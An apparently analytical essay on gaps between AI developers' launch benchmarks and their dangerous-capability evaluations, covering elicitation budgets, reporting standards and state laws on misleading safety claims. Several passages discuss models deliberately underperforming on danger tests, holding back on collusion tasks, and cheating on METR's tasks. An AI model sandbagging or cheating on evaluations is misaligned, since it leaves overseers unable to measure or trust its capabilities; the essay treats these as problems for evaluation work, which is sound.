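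In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets the Code and California's frontier AI law. The framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, whereas severe harm in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The lower threshold brings smaller attackers into the assessment, but developers must still test for better-funded ones.

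### Limits on attackers and limits on the model

Rules based on what attackers could do cover only part of the danger. Redwood Research distinguishes human-bounding elicitation, which puts an upper bound on what a person could get a model to do, from generalization-bounding elicitation, which puts an upper bound on what the model might do because of situations that arise in deployment.

In human-bounding elicitation, a developer hires a red team to play the part of attackers. The result is a useful limit if the red team is at least as capable as the people it represents. Redwood's example is 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists, who are probably fewer and less skilled. If outside researchers publish a better scaffold, the contractors can use it too, so the developer needs to repeat the tests as methods improve.

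This works while the model stays on the developer's servers. If the developer releases the weights, no red team can represent everything the research community may do with them over the following years. The developer would have to forecast how much elicitation will improve, and could not withdraw the model if the forecast proved wrong.

Generalization-bounding elicitation is harder because the tester has to allow for a model that behaves differently when the stakes are real. One method is to train the model on some dangerous tasks and test it on others. In Redwood's example, a developer has five of each. A low score on a test task about colluding with other AI systems would not show that the model can't collude, because the training may have brought out its full ability on the first five tasks but left it holding back on collusion.

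A model that deliberately underperforms can make any rule about test settings ineffective. OpenAI concluded from its experiments with Astra that it probably could not reliably detect the model covertly underperforming.

The distinction also affects how much computation a test should allow. An attacker may have little money, but a model that causes harm while working inside an AI company could use the company's own computers. A token budget that suits a test of misuse by a lone criminal would be far too small for a test of harm by such a model.

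### An attacker with a small budget

Suppose a developer advertises a mode that spends $5,000 on each hard problem, but the attacker it has in mind can spend only $600. A rule that refers only to attackers would let the developer leave the expensive mode out of its danger tests. This is reasonable if attackers can't get the mode, and running every test as though they could would be wasteful.

A developer can spend more than the attacker and still test too weakly, because an attacker can concentrate on one target while a tester has to spread the budget over many tasks. At $10 per attempt, roughly AISI's average for a long cyber run, an attacker with $600 can make 60 attempts at one target, but a tester with $6,000 and 100 tasks can make only six attempts at each.

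If each independent attempt has a 2% chance of success, the attacker has a 70% chance of succeeding at least once, while the tester has only an 11% chance of solving any given task. The tester has spent ten times as much money overall and would still make the attack look unlikely. To match an attacker's budget, a developer has to spend as much on each task as the attacker can spend on a single target.

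Launching a product can also give attackers access to an expensive set-up, because a subscriber may pay a flat monthly fee for a mode that costs the developer much more to run. Attackers can also use stolen accounts. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes these, along with repeated attempts and attacks split across several accounts or products. It covers both small groups and well-funded attackers, so a test budget that fits only small groups would not match it.

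Weaker danger tests are therefore easiest to justify when the launch set-up is expensive and unavailable to customers, and hardest to justify when the developer is selling it.

### A model far below a threshold

In 2024, Stein-Perlman argued that weak elicitation is sometimes fine. If a model is nowhere near a dangerous level, a full test may cost a lot and reveal little, because scores near zero cannot show small improvements. The developer could use an easier or cheaper test instead, as long as it would be running the full test properly by the time a model became dangerous. If a model might already be close, the developer should have the full test ready or be prepared to pause until the test has been run.

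But the developer may be relying on the weak test to decide that the model is far from the danger threshold. AISI's hypothetical cyber example showed that a model can look far below a threshold with a small token budget, yet cross it with a larger one. Stein-Perlman recognised this problem and warned that the gap between decent and excellent elicitation can be large and unpredictable. He thought developers basically had to use the core methods, such as fine-tuning, step-by-step reasoning and simple tools, because these can improve a model's performance so much.

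Easier tasks are usually a safer way to save money than weaker settings. A model that has good tools and plenty of time but fails at tasks clearly simpler than the dangerous one is unlikely to manage the dangerous one. If it fails at the full task with poor tools and little time, the cause could be either the model or the set-up. Easier tasks also give earlier warning, because a model's score on them may rise from 20% to 60% while its score on the full task is still zero.

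The safety margin a developer needs also depends on whether it can correct a mistake. If someone finds a better scaffold after the launch, a developer that controls access to the model can add safeguards or withdraw it. Neither remedy helps once someone has stolen the weights.

### Lower bounds and claims that an ability is missing

In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI describes any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in real use. It repeats the warning in the Astra card, but in the same chapter it states without qualification that Astra "does not reach our High threshold" in AI self-improvement. It had said the same about all three GPT-5.6 models in July. A lower bound can't by itself show that a model falls short of a threshold.

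The conclusion requires another number. If S is the measured score, T is the threshold and g is the most that better elicitation could add, the model is below the threshold only if

S + g < T

OpenAI publishes S for most tests and T for some, but not g. For Astra's four tests of Critical ability in biology, readers can still see how large g would have to be. Three of the scores below are the better of two results, one from the ordinary model and one from a helpful-only version.

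| What the model had to predict | Astra's score | Threshold | Improvement needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a virus shell package their genes | 0.528 | 0.600 | 0.072 |
| Effects of mutations in a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Which coronaviruses enter which animals' cells | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Mutations in a virus that infects bacteria (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 | 3.18 |

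The tests use different scales, so the last column doesn't rank them by difficulty. Still, Astra would have needed large improvements on three of the four, which makes OpenAI's conclusion about biology plausible despite the disclaimer. OpenAI also worded that conclusion carefully. It wrote that Astra does not need to be treated as Critical, which is a decision about safeguards, not a claim to know the model's limits. The thresholds are uncertain, since OpenAI called them preliminary and based the last three partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

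OpenAI reports what it calls a conservative upper bound on its tests for the High level in biology, which counts refusals and incomplete answers as correct. On the tacit knowledge test, this raised Astra's score from 63.3% to 90%, past the 80% threshold. On a test of errors in laboratory protocols, it raised the score from 41.4% to 45.4%, still below the 54% threshold. Better tools or more attempts might have raised that second score further, because the adjustment doesn't account for questions that Astra tried to answer and got wrong.

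A safety margin can reconcile the disclaimer with a decision that a model is below a threshold. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says it uses such margins and has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. Under the EU's Code, the margin must take account of possible under-elicitation. But OpenAI did not state a margin for Astra's self-improvement tests, and it did not publish the threshold for the debugging test either, so readers cannot check whether the margin was large enough.

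OpenAI could have taken the cautious option and rated Astra High in self-improvement with little extra burden. The only safeguard that the Preparedness Framework lists for that rating is a set of security controls, which the framework already required because Astra was rated High in biology. By giving the higher rating, OpenAI would have warned the public that AI research might be starting to speed up.

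## Rules that tie safety results to launch claims

Standards based on what attackers could do let a developer advertise a stronger set-up than it used in its danger tests, as long as no attacker could match the advertised set-up. Other proposals call for comparing a developer's danger tests with its own products and advertising, or at least for publishing enough that readers can make the comparison.

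### Testing every configuration on sale

The simplest rule would require a developer to run its danger tests on every configuration it sells or advertises. A configuration is a model together with its reasoning effort, tools, scaffold and any parallel computation. Under this rule, OpenAI could not have advertised GPT-5.4 Pro's benchmark scores while publishing danger results only for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

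In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* ("SOTA" means state of the art), Mahajan and his co-author (2026) came close to proposing such a rule. They argued that safety researchers need results for the best available system, including any parallel computation, because that system can be meaningfully more capable than the model alone. They took Pro's much higher price and separate listing for developers as signs that OpenAI also thinks the difference is large. They suggested that outsiders begin with four existing tests and run them after every major release that lacks a substantive system card.

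In *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* (2024), Stein-Perlman proposed a rule that requires less testing. Once models reach dangerous levels of capability, a developer should test only the most powerful model it plans to deploy in each way, such as by publishing the weights, selling closely monitored access or using the model only inside the company. But it isn't always obvious which version is strongest, and Stein-Perlman noted that sometimes no single model is best on every test. Google's Deep Think mode, for example, did worse than the ordinary Gemini 3.1 Pro in cybersecurity.

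No large developer appears to follow the full rule. Google published separate dangerous capability test results for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. OpenAI tests Pro only where it judges that parallel computation could materially affect the risks or safeguards, so it has to guess a test's result before deciding whether to run it.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks anyone testing the capabilities of the company's models to include at least a baseline run in Codex, OpenAI's coding product. The test then covers a set-up that customers are likely to use, as well as any simpler one that the tester prefers.

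A configuration rule would also have to cover the model name under which a score is listed. In the launch post for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI listed an ExploitGym score of 30.4% under the name Claude Fable 5.1. According to a footnote, the score came from Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards. Someone who bought Fable might get much less help with hacking.

### Curves and matched budgets

McFadyen and colleagues recommended comparing models at matched budgets, and AISI already runs some tests at several budgets. A reporting rule based on this would have developers publish a curve of scores against computation and compare two models only at the same amount of computation. To tie a dangerous capability test to a launch, the developer would include in that test's curve a score at the budget used for its advertised results.

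OpenAI's playbook says that if a score is still rising at the largest budget, evaluators should present it as the result for that budget and not as the model's limit. In AISI's simulated network attacks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still improving at 100 million.

The playbook also suggests reporting the expected cost of each success when a tester can repeat attempts. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the average cost per success is

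c / p

Suppose a short run costs $2 and succeeds 1% of the time, while a long run costs $50 and succeeds 40% of the time. A success costs $200 on average with short runs and $125 with long ones. A developer that tested only short runs would report a reassuring 1% success rate and overestimate how much an attacker would have to spend.

Testers also have to decide whether to give models equal tokens, time or money. If one model costs $10 per million tokens and another costs $50, giving each a million tokens means spending five times as much on the second. Equal time limits favour the faster model. OpenAI recommends that reports give turns, tokens, attempts, running time and cost, so readers can choose the comparison that suits their question.

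When the tasks or software change, testers have to run the older models again to keep the comparison fair. METR did this when it expanded its task set and moved to new test software for its time-horizon estimates.

### OpenAI's rule on reasoning effort

OpenAI adopted part of the curve rule in the GPT-5.6 preview card, where it plotted scores across levels of reasoning effort. Under the rule in its August card, OpenAI tests capabilities at maximum effort and safe behaviour at the lowest effort available to users.

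A cautious tester looks for the highest score in a capability test, because the dangerous mistake is to understate what a model can do. In a test of safe behaviour, the dangerous mistake is to overstate how well the model behaves, so the tester looks for the lowest score. If more thinking improves both capability and safe behaviour, the tester should therefore use maximum effort for the capability test and minimum effort for the test of safe behaviour.

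When scores don't rise steadily with effort, OpenAI's August rule can miss the worst case, as in this invented example:

| Effort | Dangerous tasks solved | Requests handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 40% | 97% |
| Medium | 62% | 98% |
| Maximum | 58% | 95% |

Under the August rule, OpenAI would report 58% for capability and 97% for safe behaviour, while the cautious figures are 62% and 95%. Capability scores sometimes fall at high effort, so the better rule for danger tests is to take the highest score at any effort, as OpenAI did for Astra's launch scores.

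The highest of several scores is partly luck. Suppose a model is equally good at five effort levels, but each measured score varies randomly with a standard deviation of two points. The best of the five will be about 2.3 points too high on average. This overestimate errs on the side of caution in a danger test, but it makes the model look better than it is in a launch post.

OpenAI gave a different reason for testing safe behaviour at the lowest effort, saying that this setting represents the vast majority of use. If a model behaves less safely when it thinks for longer, tests at the lowest effort would miss the problem. Subscribers can now choose the effort themselves.

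In the introduction to the August card, OpenAI says it uses maximum effort to get an upper bound, but in the capabilities chapter it repeats its usual warning that the results are a lower bound. The statements are compatible if the first refers only to reasoning effort, but someone who read only the introduction could easily think OpenAI had found the model's limit.

A rule about settings also doesn't determine which tests a developer runs. OpenAI ran no AI self-improvement tests on the August models because the updated Sol performed much like the July version on several general tests. Skipping them may have been reasonable, but it meant the maximum-effort rule had no effect in the one category of danger where OpenAI still rated the models below High.

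### The evidence each claim needs

Requiring identical settings for every test would be a mistake, because testers make different kinds of claims with the results. OpenAI's playbook separates three:

| Claim | Appropriate set-up | Evidence to report |
|---|---|---|
| A model has a capability | The strongest credible set-up, with the tools and budget a capable user would reasonably use | Tools, effort, budget and cost, and why the set-up is a good stand-in for the claim |
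| One model is better than another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with a shared scaffold or a fixed set chosen in advance | The shared settings, token use and known limitations |
| Safeguards can withstand an attack | The strongest credible attack by the assumed attacker | The safeguards tested, the method of attack and its budget |

On this account, a developer could run a launch benchmark in a plain scaffold shared with its competitors and a danger test in a much stronger one, because each setting would suit its claim. Using the stronger scaffold for the launch benchmark but not for the danger test is much harder to defend. In the playbook, OpenAI calls avoidable under-elicitation "a measurement failure" when someone makes a claim about capability.

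OpenAI wrote the playbook for outside evaluators, but its own tests do not always meet the playbook's standard. It scored Astra on MLE-Bench Revised without the high-compute harness it had already built, and it did not publish the budget for VulnLMP, the test it used to place GPT-5.6 below Critical in cybersecurity.

Under the playbook, evaluators should also check for cheating, leaked answers, refusals, broken tasks and deliberate underperformance. In METR's test of GPT-5.4, for example, the raw results implied a time horizon of about 13 hours, but this fell to about six hours when METR stopped counting successes that came from cheating. Without such checks, a developer that strengthened its danger tests could end up measuring the model's ability to cheat.

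### What STREAM asks developers to disclose

A reader can't compare two sets of conditions unless the developer publishes both. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard for danger tests that use chemistry and biology benchmarks. They developed it with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, nonprofits and AI companies. Several of its 28 criteria cover the settings that cause elicitation asymmetries. A report should give:

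- the exact version of the model, the safeguards that were active, and any changes the testers made because of them
- the elicitation techniques, in sufficient detail
- representative results, such as the mean and maximum, with the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty
- results under alternative test conditions
- any departure from the benchmark's recommended method, with a reason.

STREAM grades the quality of the report, not the test, so a developer could get full marks for describing a weak set-up. The standard also doesn't require developers to compare that set-up with the one used for launch scores, so readers would still have to find the launch settings elsewhere. It covers only chemistry and biology, although McCaslin and colleagues think extending it to cybersecurity and AI self-improvement would be fairly straightforward.

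In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the STREAM standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None gave full details of elicitation for any test. For their best-reported tests, o3's report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Opus 4's met 11 of 23, and Gemini's met five of 19. The companies had published all three reports before STREAM existed, so they were not breaking a promise to follow it. Reed and colleagues also thought reporting had become more detailed over time.

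A test's answer format can hide a difference between two models. OpenAI tested o3 on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions from the biosecurity group SecureBio, and asked the model to pick one correct answer. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, which suggested no progress. SecureBio later tested both models in its recommended format, which requires a model to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated which format it used but had not explained how this could affect the result. By August 2026, it had switched to SecureBio's recommended format.

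### Results before and after safeguards

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation FAR.AI, proposes another rule. Under this rule, a developer should test a version of the model that refuses nothing and is at least as capable as the product on harmless tasks, then test the product with its safeguards. The first result estimates what an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards. The second shows whether the safeguards work against the attacks the testers tried.

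In *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues illustrated the idea with four models. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated the models' hazardous knowledge by asking chemistry questions harmless enough not to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as dangerous requests and counted how often the models complied.

| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests followed |
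|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 look equally dangerous on the chemistry questions but very different on the requests. A developer that published only one column would hide either o1's chemistry knowledge or GPT-4o's tendency to comply with the requests.

This rule would also help readers compare danger scores with launch scores. If a helpful-only model scores 60% on a danger test and the product scores 20%, readers can see how much the safeguards lower the score.

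Bowen and colleagues found that OpenAI had reported results for o1 both with and without safeguards. Anthropic had reported only tests of a "low-refusal" version of Claude, and Google only tests of Gemini 1.5 with its safeguards. In 2026, OpenAI tested both the standard and helpful-only versions of Astra on its new biology tests. On the tacit knowledge test, OpenAI counts refusals as correct. This takes less work than testing another version, but it is less accurate because the model might have got some of those questions wrong if it had answered.

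### Bans on misleading statements

Neither California nor New York requires developers to use the same settings for launch benchmarks and danger tests. But both states prohibit certain misleading statements about AI safety, and a developer that uses different settings without disclosing it might sometimes break those rules.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars a frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models" or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The law exempts statements made "in good faith" that were "reasonable under the circumstances". The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

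New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Under the version the legislature passed in June 2025, a large developer must not "knowingly make false or materially misleading statements or omissions" in or about the documents the act requires. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing with lawmakers on amendments to bring it closer to California's law, so the final wording may differ.

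Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 20% of a set of cyberattack tasks, below its 50% threshold, and concludes that the model poses little catastrophic risk. It doesn't mention that it allowed one attempt per task, or that the parallel mode it sells solved 60%. The 20% figure is true, but the conclusion could still mislead readers, and the omission seems material because the higher score would have crossed the threshold. California could have a case, and the June version of New York's act fits this example even better because it includes the word "omissions", but New York would have to prove that the developer knew it was misleading people.

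A weaker set-up would be much harder to challenge if the developer had fully disclosed it. The developer could also argue that its choice was reasonable because experts disagree about how many attempts a test should allow. A launch score will often fall outside SB 53, since a claim about mathematics or office work isn't a statement about catastrophic risk.

California's ban on misleading statements about safety frameworks may be more useful. If a developer promises in its framework to test its strongest product settings, tests weaker ones, and then says it kept the promise, the state could compare the promise with the test without deciding how hard testers should try to elicit dangerous capabilities. But the ban also gives developers a reason to make vague promises, such as OpenAI's statement that its tests are "intended" to approximate what attackers could do.

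### The rules applied to three cases

The table applies the rules to three cases: the GPT-5.5 Pro biology score that OpenAI left out of its chart, the Google DeepMind research test whose score rose from about 0.15 to 0.72 with several attempts, and OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5.5's two-hour ExploitGym score with GPT-5.6 Sol's six-hour score.

| Rule | GPT-5.5 Pro | DeepMind's research test | ExploitGym |
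|---|---|---|---|
| Test every configuration sold | OpenAI had already met it on this test | No effect, unless DeepMind sold a mode with several attempts | No effect |
| Report curves | Pro and the ordinary model would be on one chart | Both scores would appear from the start | Both models would have scores at both limits |
| Compare at matched budgets | Readers would see that Pro used more computation | No effect, as the problem was not a comparison between models | OpenAI could not compare a two-hour score with a six-hour one |
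| Disclose settings, as in STREAM | OpenAI would have to describe the parallel set-up | Readers would know that the low score allowed only one attempt | OpenAI had already disclosed the limits |
| Test before and after safeguards | Readers could separate the effect of refusals from that of computation | No effect | No effect on the time limits |
| OpenAI's effort rule | No effect | No effect | No effect |
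| Bans on misleading statements | Unlikely to apply, as OpenAI gave the score in the text | California's ban was not yet in force | Unlikely to apply, as OpenAI gave the limits |

Curves would have helped in all three cases, but only if they covered the right setting, which was parallel runs for Pro, attempts for DeepMind's test, and time for ExploitGym. OpenAI's curves over reasoning effort would not have exposed any of these problems.

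Disclosure would have helped most with DeepMind's test, because a reader who knew about the single attempt could have discounted the 0.15, though they would have needed more data to work out the 0.72. OpenAI disclosed the limits on ExploitGym and still made an unfair comparison, so only a rule about the comparison itself would have prevented it.

### Objections

Cost is the most obvious objection. A developer with three models, five effort levels and an optional parallel mode has 30 configurations. Running ten danger tests on each, with and without safeguards, would produce 600 sets of results. Mahajan and his co-author called cost the main obstacle even to their much smaller programme.

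A developer could save most of this money by running the full range only on cheap tests and using expensive ones for the strongest set-ups. It could also skip tests that cannot change a rating, though researchers would lose results they could have used to track progress. OpenAI skipped one of its three biology tests for the Critical level in August because the updated Sol had already fallen short on the other two, and OpenAI requires a majority of the tests to reach their thresholds.

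The largest developers can probably afford much more testing. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. At an assumed $2 an hour, that is $1.4 million, enough for more than 230 runs like the one that cost Mahajan and his co-author $6,000. A small developer would find additional testing much harder to afford.

Publishing details of dangerous capability tests could also help attackers. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, recommends fully disclosing methods for public benchmarks. But for biology tests more generally, it recommends sharing in-depth methods and descriptions of model enhancements only within trusted networks. Outsiders might then not see the settings behind some of the most important dangerous capability tests.

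Most of the numbers needed to detect an asymmetry between launch tests and danger tests are safe to publish. An attacker learns little from knowing that a developer allowed five attempts and a million tokens, but a prompt that gets a model to design a pathogen should stay secret. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and including that body's statement in the report. Reed and colleagues suggest that this body could confirm whether the elicitation followed best practice. It could also check the launch settings and state whether the danger tests were at least as strong as the launch tests.

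Developers may also want to keep a scaffold secret from competitors. Stein-Perlman suggested that they show its strength on a public benchmark such as SWE-bench, where others have published results. He thought the team that runs specialised danger tests might also run general benchmarks. Good scores would give outsiders some evidence that the team's danger tests were competent. This would directly connect launch benchmarks and safety tests, although a scaffold that works well for coding may still work poorly for biology.

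A developer could comply with a rule requiring equal settings by weakening its launch tests instead of strengthening its danger tests. Competition discourages this, since lower scores make a product look worse. But a developer could stop advertising an expensive mode's scores and keep selling the mode. The rule should therefore cover products as well as advertisements, and it should set minimum settings for danger tests rather than require equal ones.

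Equal settings may also both be too weak. If a developer spends $50 per task on its launch benchmarks and danger tests, the results are consistent but could badly underestimate an attacker who can spend $600 on one target. A combined rule would set the budget for each dangerous task at

danger-test budget ≥ max(launch budget, product budget, attacker's budget)

In this example, the minimum would be $600 per task, assuming the product uses no more than that. If the developer advertised a mode that spends $5,000 per task, the minimum would rise to $5,000, even though the attacker couldn't afford it. Testing present misuse doesn't require that much, but the larger budget would give early warning of what attackers could do once the price fell. To limit the cost, the developer could spend up to $5,000 per task on a random sample and up to $600 per task on the rest.
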